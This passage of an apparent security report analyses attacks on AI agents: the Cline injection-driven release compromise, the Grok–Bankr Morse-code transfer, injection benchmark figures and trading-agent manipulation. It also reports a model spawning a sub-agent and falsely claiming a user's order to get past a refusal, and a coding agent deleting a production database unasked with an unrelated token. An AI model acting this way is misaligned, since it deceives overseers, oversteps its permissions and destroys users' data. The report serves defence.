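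An attacker can also reach one agent through another. The attacker controls or misleads an agent whose output a second agent accepts, then uses the second agent's access. The first agent may have almost no access of its own. In one such case, the trading agent Bankr transferred cryptocurrency in response to a post by the chatbot Grok. The six agencies warn that attackers may also alter, replay or forge the messages that agents exchange.

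In one scenario, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support tickets. An attacker compromises the component. The agent still relies on permission decisions made at start-up, so it can call sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check each time. From there the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

A sub-agent can do little to verify who gave an order. In the September 2026 system card (a developer's report on the testing of a model) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a sub-agent that refused to review a code change because the order had come from another agent and not from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new sub-agent and told it, in the user's name, that the order came from the user. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs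 it monitored. But an attacker who controlled the first agent could write the same message.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can use all the permissions they grant, without involving the model, until they expire or someone revokes them. The six agencies say that keys are easiest to steal when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. An attacker who takes control of an agent by another route, even for a few minutes, may also copy a key that works for months.

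### The procurement scenario, step by step

In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of May 2026, the attack on a hypothetical procurement agent combines several of these routes in six steps.

1. To reduce friction, a company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
2. The company does not review this access after launch, while other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and to trust its actions.
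3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow.
4. Through the tool, the attacker inherits the agent's privileges. **Narrower access would have stopped the attack here.**
5. With carefully written requests, the attacker has contracts changed and payments approved. No alert goes off.
6. The logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

The agencies do not name the tool, but suppose it looks up delivery dates. If it had its own credential, valid only for reading delivery dates, an attacker who compromised it could have used it only to read those dates. Step 4 is possible because a minor tool operates with the access of the agent that calls it.

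Separate credentials help less if the compromised tool instead tricks the agent into making the payment, by returning false information or planted instructions. The agent needs permission to approve purchases to do its job, but the company could remove its permission to change contracts, limit the size of payments, and restrict them to existing suppliers. With those limits, the attacker in step 5 could not have changed the contracts but might still have obtained some small payments.

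The logs in step 6 are accurate, since the procurement agent did act. But investigators would need to know which text or tool result preceded each approval, and an ordinary finance system log does not contain that.

### The Cline incident

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline. Much is publicly known about how the attack probably worked, because the security researcher Adnan Khan had already found the weakness.

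According to the security company Snyk, Cline added an agent to its GitHub page on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming issue reports. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude. Willison (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that any GitHub user could trigger the agent by opening an issue, and that the issue's title went straight into the prompt. The agent could also run shell commands and write files, so a stranger could run commands on its host machine by putting instructions in the title. Khan submitted a report on 1 January 2026.

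An attacker who controlled that machine still needed a way to reach Cline's releases. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the agent's job shared a cache with the job that publishes new versions. The cache is a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster. Kanchi's paper, less exactly, describes the agent as sharing credentials with the release system. Snyk explains how an attacker could use the cache. The planted instruction makes the agent install a package that contains the attacker's code. That code fills the cache until the old files drop out, then replaces them with altered ones. When the release job runs at night, it loads the altered files, and the attacker's code copies the three tokens that Cline uses to publish its software. The sorting agent doesn't need a release token for this to work, because it can change files that the release job loads.

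On 17 February, someone used a still-valid token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that this version installed OpenClaw without users intending it. Cline, which called OpenClaw non-malicious, withdrew the version after about eight hours and revoked the token the same day. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of 4,000 downloads, which may not mean 4,000 machines, since one machine can download a package more than once.

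The unauthorised release and the weakness that Khan found are both certain, but it is less certain that the attacker used that weakness to make the release. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker obtained the token, and according to the AI Incident Database, the attacker only "reportedly" used prompt injection. Prompt injection is the most likely explanation, because it could have exploited the weakness to reach the token that the attacker used.

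Narrower access would have stopped this attack at two points. The sorting agent only needed to read and label issues, which doesn't require a shell. With only those abilities, it could have mislabelled some issues but not run commands. Giving the release job its own cache would have protected the tokens even if the attacker had gained full control of the sorting agent.

### How often a fixed attack succeeds

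Early benchmarks showed that injection works, but they tested models that few companies still use, in settings further from real use than those of newer tests. InjecAgent (2024) planted text in single, simulated tool calls. AgentDojo (2024) gave agents a curated set of tools for tasks such as email and banking.

For LivePI, Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a real server with working test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted content affected the agent's behaviour and the attacker achieved their goal. For each of the 169 cases, they counted one recorded run per model, using attacks fixed in advance. The table shows success rates as percentages.

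| Channel (cases) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (169) | 10.7 | 16.6 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| Group chat (15) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email (50) | 2 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Local documents (50) | 0 | 12 | 34 | 50 | 30 |
| Links to code repositories (4) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Online tutorial (50) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

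The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, but 15 of those were group chats, where OpenClaw's labelling was at least partly to blame. In the 154 cases that weren't group chats, it failed three times, or about 2%. GLM-5 followed planted instructions in half of the local documents, so the model itself is a much larger part of the problem there. Code repositories look dangerous for every model, but four cases are too few to estimate a rate.

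INFUSE is larger, with 26,220 undefended runs across 19 models. On average 19.6% of attacks succeeded, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average is a poor estimate for current agents, because the 19 include models as old as GPT-3.5-Turbo and as small as Llama-3.2-3B. General ability only weakly predicted resistance. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the success of attacks was only −0.28. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so a company cannot rely on refusals to alert it to an attack.

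Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on a subset of runs in which 58.2% of attacks succeeded. Filters designed to catch unsafe chat messages reduced the success rate only to about 44%. Adding instructions to the agent's prompt reduced it to 14.3%, though some models then did worse at their legitimate tasks.

The lowest recent figures come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and model developers. It consists of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan took the attacks from public competitions and kept those that worked on many models. Anthropic reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts when its special protections against injection are not in use.

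| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out those of its own models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. Its figures are also one version old, since it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

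The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan test as 4.7% for one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The risk at first rose almost as fast as predicted, then more slowly, probably because the model resisted some kinds of attack however often they were tried. A single-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker, and extrapolating from it with this formula exaggerates that risk.

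### What changes when attackers adapt

All these attacks were chosen before the test, whereas a real attacker can study a failure and try something else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition that allowed this. Participants attacked 13 models through a web page and saw the agent's response to each attempt. More than 8,000 attacks succeeded, including at least one against every model. The models were from late 2025, such as the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families, and most ran without the extended reasoning that current agents normally use.

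Anthropic's system card has newer evidence from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to improve its attacks. Shade practises on 40 coding scenarios, then gets 200 attempts at each one. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic tested each model with and without probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. All the models in the table used extended reasoning.

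| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped most individual attempts against three of the four models, but they hardly changed the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. The number of scenarios matters more when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

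Fable 5.1's own resistance is hard to judge from this table because an older model, Opus 4.8, answered about 64% of the requests. Opus 4.8 takes over when Anthropic's classifier for dangerous cybersecurity requests intervenes. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the two groups are not comparable. The distinction hardly matters to a company using the product, since the classifier had sent its agent's tasks to a model more vulnerable to these attacks.

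Results also vary by setting. An earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 when the agent operated a graphical screen. The pattern was the reverse in February 2026, when VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, but that their success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt on a graphical screen without safeguards. The later coding results suggest that February's 0% depended partly on the attacker. They do not mean that models have become worse at coding safely, because they come from different models and a better attacker.

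The same caution applies to the headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based injection. The Decoder based it on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, with Anthropic's software around the model. Anthropic later tested ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. None succeeded against Opus 5 with its full safeguards on, which include a check on outgoing actions, but attacks succeeded in seven scenarios when the safeguards were off. However, Anthropic's testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not rework them against the new safeguards. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security, and cites *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues on adaptive attacks that bypass published defences. LivePI's defence, which combines an input filter with a check on each tool call, also stopped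 every attack in its test, but Zhao and colleagues had written its rules for those attacks.

Shade probably overstates what most attackers can do. It practises on the scenarios it will face, while a real attacker seldom knows how a company has set up its agent. Anthropic also points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. But Shade may also understate the danger, because Anthropic says it trained against earlier Claude models and does not mention training against the probes.

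Detection protects less when an attacker spreads the attempts over many targets. If someone sends the same email to a thousand companies, each company sees only one attempt. At the 0.1% success rate that Gray Swan measured for a single attempt against Fable 5.1, about one of those companies would have a compromised agent.

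## Unauthorised trades and transfers of money

An agent that trades shares or pays bills sends requests to a broker, bank or wallet service, and money moves only if the service accepts them. How much a compromised agent can lose therefore depends on which requests the service accepts and on how easily an attacker can mislead the model.

### From a decision to a settled transaction

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a trading agent's decision as four values: an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and two prices for closing the position later, one to take a profit and one to cut a loss. The software around the model turns these values into an order and sends it to the broker with the client's credential. The broker checks the credential and the account, then passes the order to an exchange, which matches it with another trader's order. In the United States,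 the shares and the cash normally change hands one business day after the trade.

A payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, takes fewer steps. The agent requests a transfer from a wallet service, which signs it with the wallet's private key and broadcasts it. The network then adds the transfer to the ledger, often within seconds. According to developer documentation for Base, one such blockchain, the agent can request transactions without seeing the key. A compromised agent therefore cannot copy the key, but it can still ask the service to sign a harmful transfer.

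A company can put a limit in its own software, between the model and the broker. This stops a misled agent but not someone who steals the credential and contacts the broker directly. A limit at the broker or wallet service covers both cases because it applies to anyone who presents the credential. Exchanges can also pause trading, but they do so in response to prices and cannot tell what an individual client intended.

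Regulators already require some of these limits for ordinary trading software. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a US rule that makes brokers with market access block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and a European rule that makes algorithmic traders check orders before sending them and keep a switch that cancels all unexecuted orders. A credit limit mainly stops orders that a client cannot pay for, so an agent can still lose money that the client has.

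### Why blockchain transfers are harder to reverse

A bank that learns of a fraudulent transfer can ask the receiving bank, which knows whose account it is, to freeze or return the money, though this often fails if the recipient has already withdrawn it. On a public blockchain, no institution can normally undo a confirmed transfer, and the recipient may be anonymous. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, recovery then depends on counterparties, public pressure or law enforcement. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* reports that when Bankr, a cryptocurrency trading service, was breached, its own agent told a user that confirmed transactions could not be reversed. Bankr pledged to reimburse the victims.

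An unauthorised share trade usually stands too, unless the price was so obviously wrong that the exchange cancels it. But the proceeds stay in the client's account, and the client can trade back, losing the change in price plus any costs. A thief who causes a transfer gets the whole sum, whereas someone who causes a trade gains nothing from it unless they had already bet on the price moving.

### The Grok and Bankr transfer of 4 May 2026

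Bankr's agent accepts instructions in ordinary language, including public posts on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One such wallet belonged to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker gave Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked the agent's full transfer functions. Rivera Campos's *How Grok got prompt-injected* (2026) adds that the token let the wallet bypass the standard transfer limits. The attacker then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it in a public reply, which contained a plain instruction addressed to Bankr. Bankr treated this as a command from the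 wallet's owner, then signed and broadcast a transfer of 3 billion DRB, a minor cryptocurrency. The attacker soon sold the DRB.

The attacker got Grok to translate a text, and Bankr treated the translation as an order. The attack required no stolen key or flaw in the blockchain's code, and the translation would have been harmless on its own. Bankr was designed to obey the account that controlled the wallet. The mistake was to treat everything Grok posted as the owner's wish, even though anyone could get Grok to post text of their choosing. Bankr's developers had seen this danger and blocked Grok's replies in an earlier version of the agent, but they left the block out when they rewrote it.

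If BeInCrypto's account is right, a stranger could expand a wallet's permissions simply by sending it a gift, which may be the worse design error. CryptoSlate instead reports that the attacker identified a membership token already in the wallet. In both accounts, nobody responsible for the wallet had decided that it should be able to send 3 billion tokens to a new address.

Estimates of the amount taken from the Grok-linked crypto wallet range from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives about $150,000 for the loss and $174,000 for the tokens' value when they moved, while CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, a database entry with AI-generated text, gives two ranges within those limits. The token's price moved when the attacker sold, so a single figure would be too precise.

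About 80% of the funds were returned, according to 0xDeployer. The remaining 20%, worth $30,000 to $40,000 at these valuations, was still in dispute when the reports appeared. Some reports described that share as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the whole incident theft and said the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

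Bankr has since restored the block on Grok in a stricter form. It also offers account owners keys with restricted permissions and a setting that stops replies on X from triggering transactions. BeInCrypto presents these options as new, whereas CryptoSlate says they were already available. If they were, they did not help Grok's wallet, which was created automatically and had no administrator to switch them on, so its safety depended on the default settings.

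Bankr says it does not hold the wallet's keys. According to Base's documentation, Bankr stores and manages the keys of the agent wallets it provides. The two statements may concern different products, but in either case Bankr signed the transfer, so it could have refused.

### AiXBT and Freysa

On 18 March 2025, the trading bot AiXBT lost 55.5 ether, then worth about $105,000. There are two conflicting accounts of how this happened. In one, the attacker manipulated the model into sending the money. In the other, which comes from AiXBT's own team, the attacker broke into the web panel the team used to run the bot and queued two fraudulent instructions. The security company Zealynx accepts the team's version in its blog post *When AI controls DeFi vaults, prompt injection becomes remote code execution*, but it cites no independent investigation, and the team had a product to defend. Still,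 the team's version seems likelier, because the team responded by replacing its keys and moving to another server, which makes more sense after a break-in than after a conversation with the bot.

If the attacker did use the panel, even a model fully resistant to prompt injection would have sent the money, because the instructions came through the operator's own channel. A transfer cap or a list of approved recipients would have worked in either version of events, as long as nobody could change it from the panel.

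In a public contest in November 2024, an AI agent called Freysa guarded a prize of 13.19 ether (about $47,000) under instructions never to transfer the money. According to Zealynx, the 482nd attempt succeeded because the contestant persuaded the model that the function for paying money out was for receiving it. This wasn't theft, since the contest invited such attempts, but it illustrates why instructing a model not to make payments is a weaker safeguard than giving it a wallet that can't make them.

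### Injected orders and false news

The attacker in the Grok case supplied an order, but an attacker can also supply false information that gives an agent a reason to act. Suppose a client has authorised an agent to trade shares on the news, and somebody publishes a false report that a company's chief executive has been arrested. The agent sells the client's shares in the company. A permission limit would not block the sale because, as with paying a forged invoice that matches a purchase order, the action is both permitted and part of the agent's assigned task.

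*Fake News, Real Crashes*, from October 2026, compares the two kinds of attack. Wang and Saxena gave a simple trading agent real market data on 15 US stocks and added one planted item to the text it read. The attacker in their scenario can only post in public. They measured the success of a planted text A as

ASR = (1/R) Σ 1[π_r(m, x ⊕ A) ≠ π_0(m, x)],

where m is the market data, x the ordinary news, π_0 the agent's decision without the planted text, and π_r its decision in the r-th of R runs with it. The term in brackets counts 1 if the action or the number of shares changed. In 150 repeat runs without any planted text, the decision never changed.

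False information changed the agent's decision in 61.7% of 3,750 runs, and injected instructions changed it in 13.8% of 3,000 runs. One of the four types of instruction was meant to make the agent misuse tools, which it did not have. Excluding that type, the rate for instructions is 16.2%. Two short false reports, about an arrested chief executive and a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue, changed every decision on all 15 stocks. Adding up to 240 other headlines to the feed did not protect the agent in a test on three of the stocks.

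When the researchers removed the named source or the urgent tone from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. They tested each report on only one stock in this part of the study, so the exact figures may not generalise. Real breaking news also has a named source and an urgent tone, so a filter that removed items with these features would hide events the agent should react to.

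The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Wang and Saxena defend the choice by arguing that news loses its trading value quickly, so people who trade on it want fast, cheap models. They also tested some newer models. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of cases on five of the strongest attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false item was labelled as adversarial, but it did in 46% of trials when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline. All of these models are now well behind the best available, and current models may change their decisions less often.

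The measure also counts changed decisions that lose the client no money, and an agent that cancels a planned purchase is included. Wang and Saxena ran the agent over two months of real prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of the client's money and $10,000 of borrowing. Each false report that favoured buying led it to commit $16,000 to $17,000. Yet after a sustained campaign of such reports, the accounts ended on average $1,309 ahead of where they would have been, mostly because one stock rose. A campaign of bad news cost $309 on average. To profit from false news, an attacker would need capital and a position of their own, so it is a less direct way to steal than a transfer. Its advantage is that one post affects every agent that reads the feed.

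Having several agents assess the news helped only in some arrangements. On a smaller set of eight stocks, attacks changed 75% of a single agent's actions. When three analysts reported to an aggregator, which briefed the trader, the rate was 9%. When three analysts debated as equals, it was 74%, because the debate made the false report look like a consensus.

### Attacks on what an agent believes it owns

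In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) assumed stronger attackers, who can alter the agent's instructions, tools or records. They replayed one October's prices for about 100 large US technology and other stocks, starting with $5,000 and ignoring trading costs. An "adaptive" agent chose its own tools, and a "procedural" one followed fixed stages. Each run contained one kind of attack. The table gives the percentage return over the month.

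| Attack | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, attacked | Procedural, clean | Procedural, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.59 | 5.26 | – | 5.83 |
| Altered instructions | 7.81 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| False entries in the trading record | 7.81 | 1.88 | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| False report of current holdings | 7.81 | 9.83 | 0.91 | −61.02 |

The −61% result came from a series of sales, none of which was suspicious on its own. The tampered software kept reporting that the procedural agent held a stock, so the agent kept selling it. Because the account allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the expectation of buying them back for less, the agent built up an ever larger short position while the market rose. Its positions averaged more than six times the account's capital. A broker that calculated the total position from its own records could have stopped the sales early.

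The same kind of tampering raised the adaptive agent's return, because the agent kept buying a stock without registering that it already owned it, and the price rose. A client who looked only at profit would have seen nothing wrong. In another test, a compromised tool reported that Microsoft's shares had fallen 61%. The agent spent 78% of its cash on apparent bargains, then sold everything a day later when the tool reported a recovery.

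The results cover a single month, and the paper does not estimate how much they would vary in other months. It also concludes that the procedural agent withstood false news well, but does not report that agent's return in a clean run of the same test. The −61% loss is large enough to leave little doubt about its cause, but the smaller differences could partly be due to chance.

### When many agents sell at once

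An agent that sells on a false report harms its owner, but if hundreds do so within minutes, they can also move the price. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about herding and correlated trades by AI agents.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (September 2026) describes a two-step test. Wang and Saxena first showed three models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the entire position.

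The models also read hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold every time on the forged press release that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000. Luna almost always held and asked for confirmation on the false 2013 report of explosions at the White House. Gemini sold on the same report in only 28% of cases when the text named Barack Obama, but in 96% when "the President" replaced his name. It had apparently recognised the famous hoax from its training data, and it could not recognise a new hoax that way.

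Wang and Saxena then placed agents with these habits in a simulated market, where each had 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. The fake headline caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200, and every run with 300. They also simulated a large sale by someone else and a crash that began outside the agents, and switched on one control at a time. The table shows the average deepest price fall, in per cent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

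| Control | Fake headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Second source required for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Limits on each agent's position and loss | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic halt after a sharp fall | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The second source worked only against false news. The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. When agents used a conventional stop-loss, which sells at that point instead, the price in this market fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales set off the next. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started after the fake headline, because the orders arrived over several minutes and the average price used to measure a fall dropped as they came in.

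The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The simulated stock is thinly traded, and all the agents make decisions at intervals of the same length. When each agent instead had its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. A crash would also require many agents to hold the same stock, and nobody has shown that this is common. The simulation is better evidence about which controls work than about how likely such a crash is.

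Existing designs offer little protection of this kind. Of the 15 academic trading agents the study reviewed, none describes a halt that works without waiting for the model. Seven have published code, but none of it enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. None of the code sends real orders either, so a company would have to add these limits when connecting it to a broker.

### Accounts, caps and approved recipients

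The simplest control is a separately funded account. The client deposits only as much money as they are willing to lose and gives the agent a credential for that account alone. MetaMask, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, offers a version in which the keys stay on protected servers and the agent cannot access the user's main wallet.

Caps limit what can leave an account in one order or one day. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists defaults of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Such a cap would have stopped the DRB transfer, which was worth at least 300 times as much, but only if a membership token could not lift the cap. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, gives its agent wallets a default limit of 100 USDC a month, but its spending caps count only USDC and a euro equivalent. A transfer of DRB would not count towards them, so the owner would have to block it with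 a rule on addresses.

A list of approved recipients would have stopped the DRB transfer whatever its value. Bankr offers one, with a waiting period, but leaves it off by default. Such a list does little to stop harmful trades, though. An attacker who cannot make an agent send money can try to make it buy a nearly worthless token that the attacker is selling. To prevent this, the client also needs a list of approved assets, preferably ones that trade in large volumes.

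The client can also confirm each transaction. CryptoSlate recommends that the agent only draft the transaction and that the client approve it in a separate wallet interface, where a compromised agent cannot misstate the recipient or the amount. Confirmation would probably have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet, but that wallet had no owner to ask. Confirmation protects less well against false news, because a client who reads the same headline may well agree to sell.

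Brokers began to face these choices in 2026. Robinhood's Agentic Trading, launched in beta, lets customers connect agents made by other companies through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving agents access to tools. Interactive Brokers followed with its own access for agents. Of the two, only Robinhood has published a measure of use, reporting more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September. When the agent comes from another company, the broker can control only the money and the orders. It can't check whether the agent acted on a lie, because it doesn't receive the text that led to the order.

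For a client comparing two brokers, the main difference is whether the agent trades from its own balance or from the main account. A separate balance fixes the maximum loss in advance and lets the agent trade within that limit without confirmation. If the agent uses the main account and the client confirms each order, the client can stop any trade but can lose far more by confirming one carelessly.

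### An illustrative calculation of the maximum loss

Suppose a client has $50,000 with a broker. These figures are invented for illustration. With full access, including withdrawals, a compromised agent can lose all of it in one transfer. Now suppose the broker caps the agent's orders and transfers at $500 each and $1,000 a day in total. If the client notices after d days, the most that the attacker can take is

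L = min(F, 1,000 × d),

where F is the money in the account that the agent can use. The client could also move $2,000 into a separate account for the agent, so that F is 2,000 instead of 50,000.

| Arrangement | Noticed after 1 day | After 2 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access, no caps | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Full account, $1,000 daily cap | $1,000 | $2,000 | $30,000 |
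| Separate $2,000 account, same cap | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The daily cap limits how fast money is lost, and the separate account limits the total, so a client who checks the account only once a month needs the separate account more. For a trade, the formula gives the worst-case loss, in which the asset becomes worthless. But an agent that sells $500 of shares at 5% below their value because of a false report loses only $25.

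The calculation holds only if the agent cannot borrow, sell short or top up its account from the main one. Losses from short selling have no fixed upper limit, and the procedural agent in *TradeTrap* built up positions of more than six times its capital. An agent limited to $2,000 also cannot manage a $50,000 portfolio, so a client who wants that has to accept a larger possible loss or confirm the larger orders in person.

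## Deletion of data and backups

A company can cap the payments an agent makes, but there is no close equivalent for deletion. A single accepted request can erase a database of any size, and the company's loss depends mainly on whether it still has a usable backup. An attacker who wants a ransom therefore has to make the backups unusable too.

### Why attackers target backups

In an ordinary ransomware attack, the attacker encrypts the victim's files and sells the key. A victim with a recent backup can restore the files without paying. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders. According to Everywan's *Restoring is not recovering* (2026), 66% of the organisations with encrypted data in that survey recovered it from backups, up from 54% a year earlier. Even so, 48% paid, perhaps because restoring is slow and a backup doesn't stop an attacker from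 publishing stolen data.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* warns that attackers may destroy backups to prevent recovery. They can also block recovery without deleting any backups, by locking the company out of its backup service, flooding the store with corrupted copies, or deleting the key that decrypts the good ones.

In a cloud service, one credential can often reach both the data and its copies, because databases, disk snapshots and backup stores are all in the same account. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes a criminal group that exploited this at a large company. The attackers took over a non-human identity, as an AI agent's would be, although no agent took part. The identity had the highest administrative role and no second login factor. The attackers reset its password,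 registered a second factor of their own, and made themselves owners of all the company's cloud subscriptions they could find. They copied the data out, then deleted storage accounts, snapshots, restore points and backup containers, and demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

### The PocketOS deletion of 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database, the live one that customers rely on, with the cloud provider Railway. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted that database, with no attacker involved. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the following sequence of events the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

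1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage that Railway attaches to a service. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for an API token, a credential for sending commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
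4. It used the token to send Railway one request, to delete the volume. Railway did not ask for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. In nine seconds the database was gone, apparently along with its backups.

The latest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

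An attacker who controlled the agent or stole this token would probably have done more damage. The agent deleted one volume, but the token covered everything in the account, and an attacker could have copied the data before deleting it.

### Railway's version

The following Tuesday, Railway published its account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms the sequence of events but differs from Crane's on the tokens and the backups.

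Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in every workspace the user belongs to |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it |
| OAuth | Whatever permissions the user grants to an outside application |

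PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind Railway offered, so Crane was wrong to say that nothing narrower was available. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation screen did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

A narrower token might not have been enough, however. The three kinds of token differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab does not say that any of them limits which commands can be sent there. A staging token would have stopped the agent, but it could not have managed domains in production, which is presumably what PocketOS wanted it for. A production token might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane's demand for tokens limited by operation, so that one made for domains can only change domains, is still reasonable.

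Railway's safeguard against hasty deletion covered only its dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects. Volumes deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the API deleted them immediately. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out any authenticated command. When Crane first complained, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Yet in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread about another customer's data, staff explained that the API bypasses the 48-hour safeguard and quoted documentation that warned of permanent deletion.

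Crane had good reason to believe the backups were gone. Before the incident, Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In Railway's *Volume Backups*, the answer to a question about how backups help if a customer deletes the volume begins "It doesn't". But according to Abdelwahab, the API call only made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for all customers, including those who have not set up their own.

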